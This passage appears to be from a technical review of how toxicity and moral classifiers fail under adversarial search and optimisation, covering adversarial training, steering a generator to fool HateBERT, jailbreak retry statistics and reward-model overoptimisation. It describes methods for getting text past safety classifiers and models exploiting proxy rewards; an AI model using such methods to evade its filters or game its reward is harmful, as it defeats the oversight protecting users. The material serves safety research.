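In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran a larger loop for hate speech with 20 trained annotators. They trained their first model, based on RoBERTa, on 11 existing data sets with 468,928 entries. From round 2 on, contrast sets like HateCheck's made up half of each round's data.

| Round | What the annotators wrote | Entries | Hateful | Subtle hate, as a share of hateful entries |
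|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything that might fool the model | 11,157 | 65% | Not recorded |
| 2 | Texts aimed at known weaknesses, and contrast sets | 9,996 | 50% | 15% |
| 3 | Texts adapted from real hateful posts, and contrast sets | 9,950 | 50% | 24% |
| 4 | Texts adapted from real hateful posts, and contrast sets | 10,152 | 50% | 29% |

Annotators fooled the model less often as the rounds went on. Accuracy on HateCheck, which also counts false positives, rose from 60% in round 1 to 95% in round 4, above Perspective's 76.6%.

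HateCheck was a separate test, but it measured skills that the model had been trained on. Vidgen worked on both projects, and the annotators often made contrast sets by negating an attack, quoting hate or changing the target, all of which HateCheck tests. The model's result is therefore good evidence that contrast sets can correct known faults, such as the mishandling of negation, but weaker evidence about faults that nobody had thought to include.

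The project also found that a model can learn the habits of the annotators who try to fool it. In round 2, some annotators reused sentence templates and changed only the group. When Vidgen and colleagues tested the model on texts by annotators excluded from its training data, its performance dropped substantially. They banned templates and took about half of each test set from annotators whose work the model had not trained on.

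### Redwood Research's injury classifier

The most ambitious attempt aimed for a classifier that would almost never fail. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, chose a simple kind of harm, physical injury, so that people could easily agree on the labels. A language model reads three sentences of a story and writes the next one. If the new sentence introduces an injury, a classifier rejects it and the language model writes another.

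The goal was to avoid any failure in use without making the stories noticeably worse. The team compared filtered and unfiltered sentences and chose the lowest threshold at which people still preferred the filtered ones almost half the time. The resulting thresholds were around 0.002, and the classifier rejected any sentence that scored higher.

Contractors attacked the classifier by hand in the first round. GPT-3 then paraphrased their successful examples, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier still passed. For the third round, contractors used a rewriting tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score. When they clicked a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with the one that would lower the score most. This process is similar to TextBugger's search, except that a person checked at every step that the injury was still in the text.

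Ziegler and colleagues then had contractors attack the repaired classifier afresh.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary story continuations | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless continuations rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
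| Estimated failures per 100,000 accepted sentences | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Adversarial training doubled the time needed to find a failure, to 26 minutes, without measurably worsening performance on ordinary text. At that rate, one person with the tool could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day. The failure rate on ordinary stories did not clearly improve, since the 95% confidence intervals run from 0 to 7.0 before training and from 0 to 5.6 after it. The 100,000 test sentences produced only two or three missed injuries per classifier, too few to tell the classifiers apart.

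The failures that contractors found after training seemed less serious, partly because of how the contractors worked. Many of their examples were borderline, such as a sentence that only implied a death. Members of the research team used different tactics and got much more explicit injuries past the classifier. In one case, about 40 minutes of work with the tool produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, which the classifier scored at 0.10%.

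The paper concludes that training made the classifier more robust to attacks like those in the training data but did not eliminate failures. The researchers later judged that they had fallen well short of their target and that their first announcement had been too positive. They suspected that the classifier had partly learned to detect the style of the attack examples, which would make it more likely to flag them without making it better at recognising injuries.

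The paper acknowledges that much of the reliability came from the strict threshold. Rejecting a quarter of harmless sentences is acceptable in a story generator, which can write replacements. But a forum that deleted a quarter of its harmless comments would lose users, so this result doesn't carry over to ordinary moderation.

### Silencing attention heads

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, looked for the parts of the classifiers that attacks exploit. Models such as BERT and RoBERTa process text in layers, and each layer contains several attention heads, which pass information between word positions. The versions in this study have 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

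The researchers trained both models on comments from Jigsaw and, separately, on ToxiGen. They then attacked them with a program that used the models' internal calculations to choose replacement words. To find the heads responsible, they set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the change in loss:

ΔLₕ = L(without head h) − L(with head h)

If ΔLₕ is positive on ordinary text, the head helps the model classify it. If ΔLₕ is negative on attacked text, the model does better without the head, which suggests that the attack works through that head.

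In RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw comments, one attention head in the sixth layer had the largest effect on both kinds of text. Silencing it raised accuracy on successfully attacked comments by 70.4 percentage points, from almost zero. The equivalent gain was 50.5 points for BERT and between 23 and 24 points for the two ToxiGen models.

The table compares this method with a form of adversarial training that makes small harmful changes to the word vectors, and with data augmentation, which adds attacked texts to the training data. Each cell gives the percentage of ordinary texts classified correctly, followed by the same percentage for attacked texts.

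| Model and data | Unrepaired | Two heads silenced | Adversarial training | Data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9 / 0.0 | 94.7 / 66.0 | 95.0 / 42.7 | 88.7 / 65.8 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5 / 0.0 | 93.9 / 73.1 | 94.9 / 69.0 | 83.6 / 59.1 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3 / 0.2 | 81.4 / 29.1 | 83.2 / 35.0 | 82.9 / 45.3 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2 / 0.0 | 85.5 / 29.8 | 86.9 / 38.7 | 86.5 / 58.9 |

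On Jigsaw comments, silencing heads gave the best results on attacked text and lowered performance on ordinary text by at most 0.6 points. On ToxiGen, augmentation was clearly better and did not lower performance on ordinary text. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the difference to the Jigsaw models' heavy reliance on one head, whereas the ToxiGen models spread the task over many.

#### Which comments the repair recovers

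The small drop in accuracy on Jigsaw text depends on the mix of comments. Only 7.9% of the comments in that test were toxic. On a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, silencing the single RoBERTa head lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, from 79.9% to 68.3%.

The gain also depends on the mix of toxic and harmless comments. The researchers attacked 7,400 Jigsaw comments, of which 583 were toxic, and succeeded with 2,415 against RoBERTa. At least 1,832 of those 2,415 must have been harmless comments that RoBERTa labelled toxic after the attack. A program that labelled every comment harmless would therefore score at least 75.9% on the successful attacks, more than RoBERTa did with the head silenced.

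Furniturewala and Zubiaga also measured the effect of silencing two heads at different shares of toxic text, which makes it possible to separate the two classes. Let H be the gain on attacked harmless comments and T the gain on attacked toxic ones. For RoBERTa, the total gain was 87.06 points when 10% of the comments were toxic and 9.90 when 90% were:

0.9H + 0.1T = 87.06

0.1H + 0.9T = 9.90

The calculation implies that silencing the heads corrected about 96.7% of the harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic, but only about 0.3% of the disguised abuse. For unaltered text, the same calculation gives a loss of about 41 points on toxic comments and a gain of about 3 on harmless ones. The paper describes these heads as detectors of toxic text. Silencing them makes the classifier label more text harmless, which is a poor defence against people trying to get abuse past it.

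The study does not report running new attacks on the repaired classifiers. The researchers chose the heads using half of the attacked texts and tested them on the other half, and results on the two halves differed by at most one point. But both halves came from attacks on the unrepaired model. An attacker with the same access could run the search again with the heads switched off and might find other replacements that work.

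They also applied the method to Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion parameters. Silencing one of its 1,024 heads raised accuracy on attacked ToxiGen texts from 3.3% to 40.6%, but they did not measure the effect on ordinary text.

### Abstention and human review

A classifier can also abstain, leaving uncertain cases to a person. The system usually does this with two thresholds, passing texts that score below t₁, removing those that score t₂ or higher, and sending the rest to a moderator. Jigsaw lists research that used a model's estimate of its own uncertainty to help choose what moderators review, and reports that this improved the combined performance of model and moderators.

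Abstention helps only with errors that score between t₁ and t₂. Suppose t₁ is 0.3 and t₂ is 0.85. Hosseini's negated insults scored between 65% and 84%, so all nine would go to a moderator, who could see that they were harmless or at least debatable. The misspelled versions scored 20% or less, so all nine would pass unreviewed. A search program that keeps lowering the score after the verdict changes can also push a text below t₁.

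Lowering t₁ catches more of these texts but gives people much more to read. Among the 100,033 ordinary story continuations in Redwood's test set, the final classifier flagged 2,445 of the 2,447 injuries and 24.5% of the harmless sentences, or about 23,900. Reviewers would have to read over 26,000 flagged sentences, with nearly ten harmless ones for each injury, which would take about 110 hours at 15 seconds per sentence. Checking the accepted sentences would be even less productive, because at the estimated failure rate a reviewer would have to read about 45,000 of them to find one injury.

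Reviewers also find adversarial texts harder to judge. Redwood's labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary story continuations but 10.2% of adversarial ones, and each disagreement needed a third opinion. In Vidgen's project, annotators' agreement on original entries (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.815 in round 2 to 0.55 in round 3, when more of the hate was subtle. Experts had to review 8% to 10% of the entries in each of the first three rounds.

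## What happens when a system is optimised against the classifier

Developers use classifiers to shape an AI system's output as well as to check what people send. They can filter a language model's training text by toxicity score, pick the lowest-scoring of several replies, or steer an agent away from actions that a moral-judgment model classifies as wrong. Training and selection favour whatever scores well, including text the classifier has misjudged, even though nobody involved wants to evade the filter. In several experiments, moderate optimisation reduced harm according to human ratings or labels. Experiments with reward models, which score replies by how much people would like them, show that much stronger optimisation can undo the gains.

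### Language models filtered for low toxicity scores

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tried to make a DeepMind language model with 1.4 billion parameters less toxic. They used three methods, alone and in combination:

- Training filter: they removed every document that Perspective scored above a cut-off from the training text. The strictest cut-off, 0.05, left only 22% of the documents.
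- Output filter: the model wrote up to four continuations of a text, and a separate classifier based on BERT scored each one. The filter returned the first continuation that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none did.
- Steering: a method called PPLM adjusted the model's internal activations towards text that a small added classifier rated as less toxic, while keeping the predictions close to the original ones.

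The test used RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of 100,000 openings from English web pages. The model continued each opening 25 times, and the table shows how often Perspective scored at least one of the 25 continuations above 0.5. Runs with steering used a sample of 10,000 openings.

| Model | No opening | Harmless openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Steering only | 5% | 25% | 76% |
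| Strictest training filter only | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter only | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| Strictest training filter and output filter | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| All three | 0% | 1% | 8% |

At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per model for toxicity. Their ratings fell along with the Perspective scores, so the methods did reduce abuse. Perspective was a useful target despite the errors other researchers had found in it.

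After the strongest measures, people judged most continuations that still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. For the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

Such a result can occur even if the model hasn't learned to fool Perspective. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 90 toxic texts and 18 harmless ones, so 83% of its flags are right. If filtering leaves only five toxic texts in 1,000, the same classifier flags four or five toxic texts and about 20 harmless ones, so less than 20% of its flags are right.

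A model that had learned to exploit Perspective's errors would write toxic text with low scores. The human ratings were poorly suited to finding such text because Welbl's team deliberately gave raters more high-scoring continuations. The team weighted the averages to correct for this, but weighting can't reveal kinds of abuse that raters never saw.

False positives limit how far anyone should lower the toxicity score. Once most flagged texts are harmless, lowering the score further mainly removes harmless text. Welbl and colleagues say it is unclear whether more optimisation would reduce toxicity as people judge it or only worsen the side effects.

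### The cost to text about minority groups

To measure the side effects, the team used the model's loss, which shows how badly it predicts real text. For a text of n tokens, the loss is:

Loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

The strictest training filter raised the loss (lower is better) from 2.30 to 2.47 on text that Perspective scored below 0.1, and from 2.62 to 3.52 on text that it scored at 0.5 or above. Overall, the filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters. But human raters found its continuations almost as grammatical and comprehensible as without the filter.

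A model trained on less abuse should predict abuse less well, so part of this loss is intended. But filtering the training data also raised the loss more on text about some groups than others. The unmodified model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for the women. Among the ethnic groups, the loss rose most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unmodified model had predicted better than sentences about European Americans. The unmodified model already predicted tweets in African-American English less well than tweets in White-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap.

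Perspective's scores were also misleading about how well filtering worked for each dialect. When the model continued tweets, Perspective flagged at least one of 25 continuations for 22% of the tweets in African-American English and 14% of those in White-aligned English. Human raters scored 100 continuations per dialect for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and the averages were 0.02 (standard error 0.03) for African-American English and 0.04 (standard error 0.04) for White-aligned English. These ratings show no sign of the gap in Perspective's results, though they are too imprecise to rule out a small one.

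The output filter seemed to avoid these problems, since it raised the loss by a similar amount for every group, between 0.09 and 0.13. Welbl and colleagues warn that this is weak reassurance. If every text has at least a probability ε of passing the filter, then filtering can't raise the loss per token by more than:

−(1/n) log ε

A filter that passes every text about men but only one in 100 about women would add at most −log(0.01)/100, or about 0.05, to the loss on a text of 100 tokens. An extremely biased filter could therefore look nearly harmless on this measure, which means a small gap in loss between groups isn't good evidence of fairness, even though a large gap is good evidence of bias.

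### The same classifier as target and standard

Welbl's team used a separate classifier for the output filter so that Perspective would not both select the outputs and score them. The separation was only partial, because the team still used Perspective to filter the language model's training data. The team also trained the second classifier on Jigsaw's Civil Comments, so it may share some of Perspective's errors. Without human ratings, the study could not have shown how much of the improvement was real.

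Hartmann and colleagues argue that much other research was circular. Some researchers trained new models using Perspective's scores as labels, then graded those models with Perspective or with a benchmark labelled by Perspective. Of the 241 papers they reviewed, 83 tested Perspective as a classifier and 18 criticised its use in research. The rest used it as a tool: 50 to study online discussion, 29 to filter training text and 61 to evaluate language models.

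Treating Perspective's labels as correct rewards a model for repeating Perspective's mistakes. If Perspective mislabels 10% of a test set, an exact copy of Perspective scores 100%, while a classifier that agrees perfectly with human readers scores 90%. Filtering training data hides errors in a similar way. If a filter removes friendly posts in African-American English, the model becomes less able to write them. A later Perspective test of the model's output won't show this loss because it counts only the toxic texts the model produces.

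Hartmann and colleagues based the argument on a review of published papers and did not measure how much the circularity increased any particular error. The experiments on filtered language models directly support one part of the argument, since they showed both the loss of minority text and the disagreement between Perspective and human raters.

Because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing it, the standard could also change between studies. Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the order of 37 language models in the toxicity ranking of HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks.

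A new language model could therefore appear less toxic than an old one simply because researchers scored it later. One of the headline results from Welbl and colleagues is a 17-fold improvement over the best earlier method on harmless openings, but they took the earlier method's figure from a 2020 paper and did not rescore its output. Any retraining of the classifier in between would have contributed to the difference, though the comparisons among their own models don't depend on the older figure.

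### A generator steered towards errors

Optimisation can also directly target a classifier's mistakes. To build the *ToxiGen* data set, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 five example sentences about a minority group, either all hateful or all harmless, and had it write another. For 14,174 of the 274,186 statements, a program called ALICE also steered GPT-3 towards words that would mislead HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to detect abusive language.

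ALICE scores each possible next word w by adding two terms:

Score(w) = λ_L log p_L(w) + λ_C log p_C(text so far, followed by w)

Here p_L is the probability that GPT-3 gives the word, and p_C is the probability that HateBERT gives to the wrong class, which is "harmless" after hateful examples and "toxic" after harmless ones. The weights λ_L and λ_C were both 0.5.

Suppose GPT-3 is writing a hateful sentence and gives one word a probability of 0.2 and another 0.1. HateBERT gives the sentence a 0.3 probability of being harmless with the first word and 0.9 with the second. With equal weights, ALICE ranks the words by the product of their two probabilities, which is 0.06 for the first and 0.09 for the second. The second word ranks higher, even though GPT-3 gives it a lower probability, because it makes HateBERT much more likely to classify the hateful sentence as harmless.

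The program kept the ten best partial sentences at each step and considered up to 100 next tokens for each. For a 30-token sentence, HateBERT might score as many as 30,000 partial sentences. TextBugger needs about 70 queries to alter a comment of average length, so the program's search was much more thorough, though it also had to produce fluent text.

| Sentences compared | Fooled HateBERT, steered | Fooled HateBERT, unsteered |
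|---|---|---|
| 250 sentences from the same 125 prompts | 26.4% | 16.8% |
| Toxic sentences in a random sample of 8,960 | 59.0% | 26.9% |
| Harmless sentences in the same random sample | 15.5% | 11.4% |

The human labels behind these figures are less certain than HateCheck's. All three annotators agreed on 55% of the 792 statements in a test set, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.46, compared with 0.93 for HateCheck. The annotators judged about 30% of the statements harmful and 4% ambiguous. In 90.5% of cases, most of them thought a person had written the text, so the search could mislead the classifier without strange wording.

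Steering sometimes changed what a sentence meant as well as how HateBERT scored it. In the sample with matched prompts, 67.7% of the unsteered sentences that followed hateful examples were toxic, compared with 40.3% of the steered ones. GPT-3 had lowered the score partly by writing less hateful sentences, which a good classifier should score lower. The other sample, which is much larger, showed the opposite, with 57.9% of unsteered and 66.9% of steered sentences toxic. But its sentences came from different prompts, so neither sample settles whether steering makes the text less hateful on average.

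The errors were fairly specific to HateBERT, the classifier that guided the search. HateBERT had an AUC of 0.72 on the unsteered part of the test set but 0.44 on the steered part, which is worse than guessing. Another classifier, ToxDectRoBERTa, had an AUC of 0.65 on the unsteered part and 0.59 on the steered part. A second classifier with different weaknesses could therefore catch some of what the first one misses, as long as the search doesn't also use the second one's scores.

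### Moral classifiers that guide game-playing agents

Researchers have used moral-judgment models to influence agents, which choose actions instead of just producing text. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, using 25 text adventures from the 1980s in which a player explores a world by typing short commands. Many of the games reward theft or violence. In walkthroughs by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

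A team of students spent six months reading the games' 400,000 lines of source code and marking every morally significant event. They gave each immoral act a severity from 1 to 3, with theft at 2 and murder at 3. The researchers used these labels only for evaluation and guided the agent with a classifier trained on the ETHICS scenarios.

The agent learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates Q(c, a), the future game points it can expect after taking action a in situation c. It normally prefers actions with a high Q. The researchers combined these estimates with the classifier's judgments, a method they call policy shaping. A simple rule of this kind is:

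Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ if m(a) > τ, and Q(c, a) otherwise

Here m(a) is the classifier's immorality score for the action, τ is a threshold and γ is a penalty. If robbing a traveller has a Q of 5 and talking to him has a Q of 3, a penalty of 10 for robbery makes the agent talk to him instead. The threshold prevents small, unreliable differences in the moral score from affecting the choice. But if the classifier scores the robbery below τ, the agent will still commit it.

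Hendrycks and colleagues report that the classifier reduced immoral behaviour throughout training, while the agent made about as much progress in the games as before. They also divided the total severity of immoral acts by the percentage of the available score the agent earned, so that an agent would not appear moral just by standing still.

This is some of the best evidence that an imperfect classifier can help, because the agent and the evaluation used different sources of moral judgment. An immoral action that fooled the classifier would still have counted as immoral in the evaluation. Research that used Perspective as both the optimisation target and the evaluation measure lacked this safeguard.

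However, the search for the classifier's errors was weak. The agent aimed for game points and the moral score only restrained it, so it benefited from an overlooked immoral act only if the act also led to points. It chose from short commands suggested by the language model GPT-2 and could not try thousands of descriptions of the same robbery. Text-game agents of the time also tended to get stuck early, so the researchers had to start them at five different points in each game, which more than tripled the number of distinct moral situations they met.

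*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) describes GALAD, a game-playing agent guided by the moral-judgment model Delphi. GALAD trained for 15,000 steps in each of eight parallel copies of a game, or 120,000 steps in total, and still acted harmfully in more scenarios than it acted beneficially. An agent can therefore follow a moral-judgment model and still do a good deal of harm. This result doesn't show that Delphi's guidance was useless, since the games offer many opportunities for harm and often reward it.

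### How the true score rises and then falls

Measuring the true score at many points as optimisation gets stronger would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold score, as the truth. They then used that model's preferences between pairs of replies to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

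The team optimised language models against a proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n replies and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model so that its replies get higher proxy scores. In both cases, the gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern known as overoptimisation.

To describe the curves, the team needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the model's replies from the original ones. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

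KL = Σᵧ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here π₀(y) is the probability of reply y before optimisation, and π(y) is its probability afterwards. KL is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling, it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If d is the square root of KL, the gold scores closely follow these formulas:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in average gold score over the original model. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. Both are fitted to data and differ between the two methods. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be exact near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

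The following curve for best-of-n uses invented values, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, with R in standard deviations of the gold score.

| Replies to choose from (n) | KL | d | Gain in true score (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here, with a value of α²/(4β), or 0.80. Choosing from four replies achieves almost two-thirds of that maximum, and choosing from 60,000 gives about the same gain as choosing from four. The gain would fall to zero at d = 4, which corresponds to about 24 million replies.

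Welbl's team used an output filter that chose from at most four continuations, so its KL was at most 0.64. On a curve like this one, that KL would still be on the rising part, which is consistent with the lower toxicity that people reported. But nobody has fitted α and β for Perspective, so its peak could be elsewhere.

The proxy and gold scores can diverge, as they did in the experiments on the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten replies, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 replies, it was an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000 replies, it was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Single questions vary like this, and the smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions.

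Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their scores remained useful for longer. Using a larger language model to write the replies barely changed where the peak occurred.

#### Where the curves may not apply

The same KL doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL to reach its peak gold score, so a developer can't take a safe KL limit from one method and apply it to the other. The methods looked more alike when compared by proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. In these experiments, the penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

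The gold model is also a language model, so it may share mistakes with its proxies that human raters would notice. If so, the curves understate overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues add that their systems were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the pattern might not hold for systems that are. They advise caution about extrapolating from their results. The experiments also measured general preference between replies rather than toxicity or moral judgment, so the shape of the curve applies to those classifiers only by analogy.

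#### Fresh labels

Gao and colleagues suggest collecting new human judgments during training and retraining the reward model on them. This resembles the rounds of adversarial training used to repair toxicity classifiers. If a developer divides the same total distance d into k rounds, and α and β stay the same in every round, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of:

βd log k

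With β = 0.2, d = 3 and four rounds, the extra gain is about 0.83. It grows slowly with more rounds, only doubling between four and 16. The researchers did not test this prediction, and it must fail at some point because the formula breaks down for very short distances.

### Later results on overoptimisation

Some newer training methods, called direct alignment algorithms, train the language model directly on human preferences. They still overoptimise, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when the share of replies that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones is used in place of the true score. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for reply length, which models often exploit,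 did not solve overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

More training data also raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived an upper limit on the true gain from optimising against a proxy trained on M comparisons:

Δ ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here Δ is the average gain in true reward, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across replies, K is the largest KL allowed, and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Because of the minimum, more data doesn't raise the bound on the gain when K is small, and more optimisation doesn't raise it once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM).

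If σ is 1, p is 0.01 and K is large, the ceiling is about 2.3 with 600 comparisons and about 4.2 with 300,000. Using 500 times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by only 84%.

The derivation assumes that the true rewards of different replies are independent and normally distributed, which is a strong simplification. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested the predicted growth with real models. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of a human judge and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its preferences. They then had each proxy choose from up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average true reward it reached.

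For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two. Curves proportional to M (57.1%) and √M (80.3%) fit far worse. For the two larger proxies trained on error-free labels, the √(log M) curve fit better than the log M curve by a statistically significant margin.

On this theory, a developer should let K grow in line with log(pM), allowing more optimisation only as the number of comparisons increases. The right limit is harder to find in practice, because p is unknown and the proxy score doesn't show when the true score has stopped rising. Someone still has to check the optimised replies against a standard that wasn't used to choose them.

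## Why a classifier that is usually right can fail under search

A classifier's accuracy is an average over the texts in a test set. It gives little information about the texts a search will pick out, because a search does not sample texts the way a test set does. Someone who wants an error can keep trying texts until the classifier gets one wrong. A system searching for something else, such as profit, can also end up choosing texts that the classifier misjudges.

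### Repeated tries

Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share e of inputs, and someone tries n inputs on which its errors are independent. The chance that all n verdicts are right is (1 − e)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one error is:

P = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Jiang and colleagues found that Delphi was correct on 92.8% of held-out items, an error rate e of 7.2%. The chance of finding an error is then about 53% within ten tries and about 98% within 50. These figures depend on what counts as an error. Fraser and colleagues give Delphi's accuracy as 80.4% when it must separate good, discretionary and bad actions, and 94.5% when good and discretionary actions are merged into one class. The chance of an error within ten tries is 89% with three classes and 43% with two.

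In practice, a classifier's errors are not independent, especially when the tries are rewordings of one question. Some questions are so clear that hardly any rewording changes the verdict, while others are borderline. The table shows the chance of finding an error on a randomly chosen question for three hypothetical classifiers, each with an average error rate of 7.2%.

| Chance of an error per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 500 tries |
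|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2% for every question | 7% | 53% | 98% | 100% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 14.4% | 7% | 48% | 86% | 99% |
| 14.4% for half the questions, 0 for the rest | 7% | 39% | 50% | 50% |

Blind retrying is less effective when error rates vary between questions, because early attempts succeed on the questions with high error rates and leave those with low ones. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, a study of repeated attempts to make language models give forbidden answers, found this kind of slowdown. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains it by the many prompts with a tiny success rate per attempt. The chance that all n attempts fail shrinks exponentially with n for each prompt, but the average over all prompts shrinks only as a power of n, as in the table's second row, where it is roughly 1/(0.144n) for large n.

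Dependence between errors can also help an attacker. An attacker who doesn't mind which harmful text gets through can drop one that the classifier keeps catching and try another. The attacker can also reuse a successful change, since Hosseini's team saw that a misspelling that worked in one comment was likely to work in others. The formula therefore tends to overstate the danger from someone who blindly rewords one question and understate the danger from someone who learns from the scores.

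### Errors too rare to sample

A guided search can find errors that random testing would almost never reveal. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones.

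The researchers then used the network's internal calculations to search for errors, moving each point only along the surface of its own sphere so that its correct label never changed. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

In a space with many dimensions, even a small patch of a sphere lies close to most of the surface. Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance d to the nearest error has a ceiling of roughly:

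d ≤ Φ⁻¹(p) / √D

Here D is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a ceiling of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in 10 million gives about 0.23. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000 little more than doubles the distance an attacker has to cover.

However, a simpler network whose design suited the task learned a perfect boundary from 50 million points. When trained on only one million, it still made no errors on 20 million random points, but adversarial examples existed.

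Language is also very different from a pair of spheres. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, concludes that this geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself, since real data may have more structure. Still, the experiment shows that a classifier can have excellent average accuracy and yet have errors near almost every input.

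### The most profitable permitted plan

Search can select a classifier's errors even when nobody is looking for them. Suppose a company's planning system produces 1,000 plans, of which 200 are harmful, and every harmful plan is more profitable than every harmless one. A filter blocks 95% of the harmful plans and never blocks a harmless one, so it permits 800 harmless plans and 10 harmful ones.

Only 1.2% of the permitted plans are harmful, so someone who picked one at random would rarely choose badly. But a system that takes the most profitable permitted plan will choose a harmful one every time, because the 10 harmful plans that the filter missed are the most profitable. This happens even if the system has no information about the filter or about which plans are harmful.

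Even a better filter would often fail. If it missed only 0.5% of 200 harmful plans, one would get through on average. If it misses each plan independently, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%, and the system would then choose a harmful plan.

The result depends on the assumption that harm and profit go together. If they are unrelated, the most profitable permitted plan is harmful only 1.2% of the time. For cases in between, suppose the profits of harmless and harmful plans are normally distributed with the same spread, but harmful plans have a higher average. With 10 harmful plans among the 810 permitted, the chance that the most profitable one is harmful is about 17% if the averages differ by one standard deviation, 70% if they differ by two and 98% if they differ by three.

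The link between harm and reward varies from task to task. Theft often earns reward in the text adventures that Hendrycks and colleagues used, but an agent summarising a report has little to gain from being abusive. Predicting whether a filter will fail under search therefore requires knowing both its error rate and how much reward an agent choosing among the permitted options can gain from the errors.

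### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which this can happen when someone selects for a proxy M instead of the true goal G:

- Regressional: M equals G plus noise, so items with a very high M usually have favourable noise as well as a high G.
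- Extremal: M and G are related in the usual range but not at extreme values. A toxicity classifier trained on ordinary comments may be unreliable on text unlike anything people normally write.
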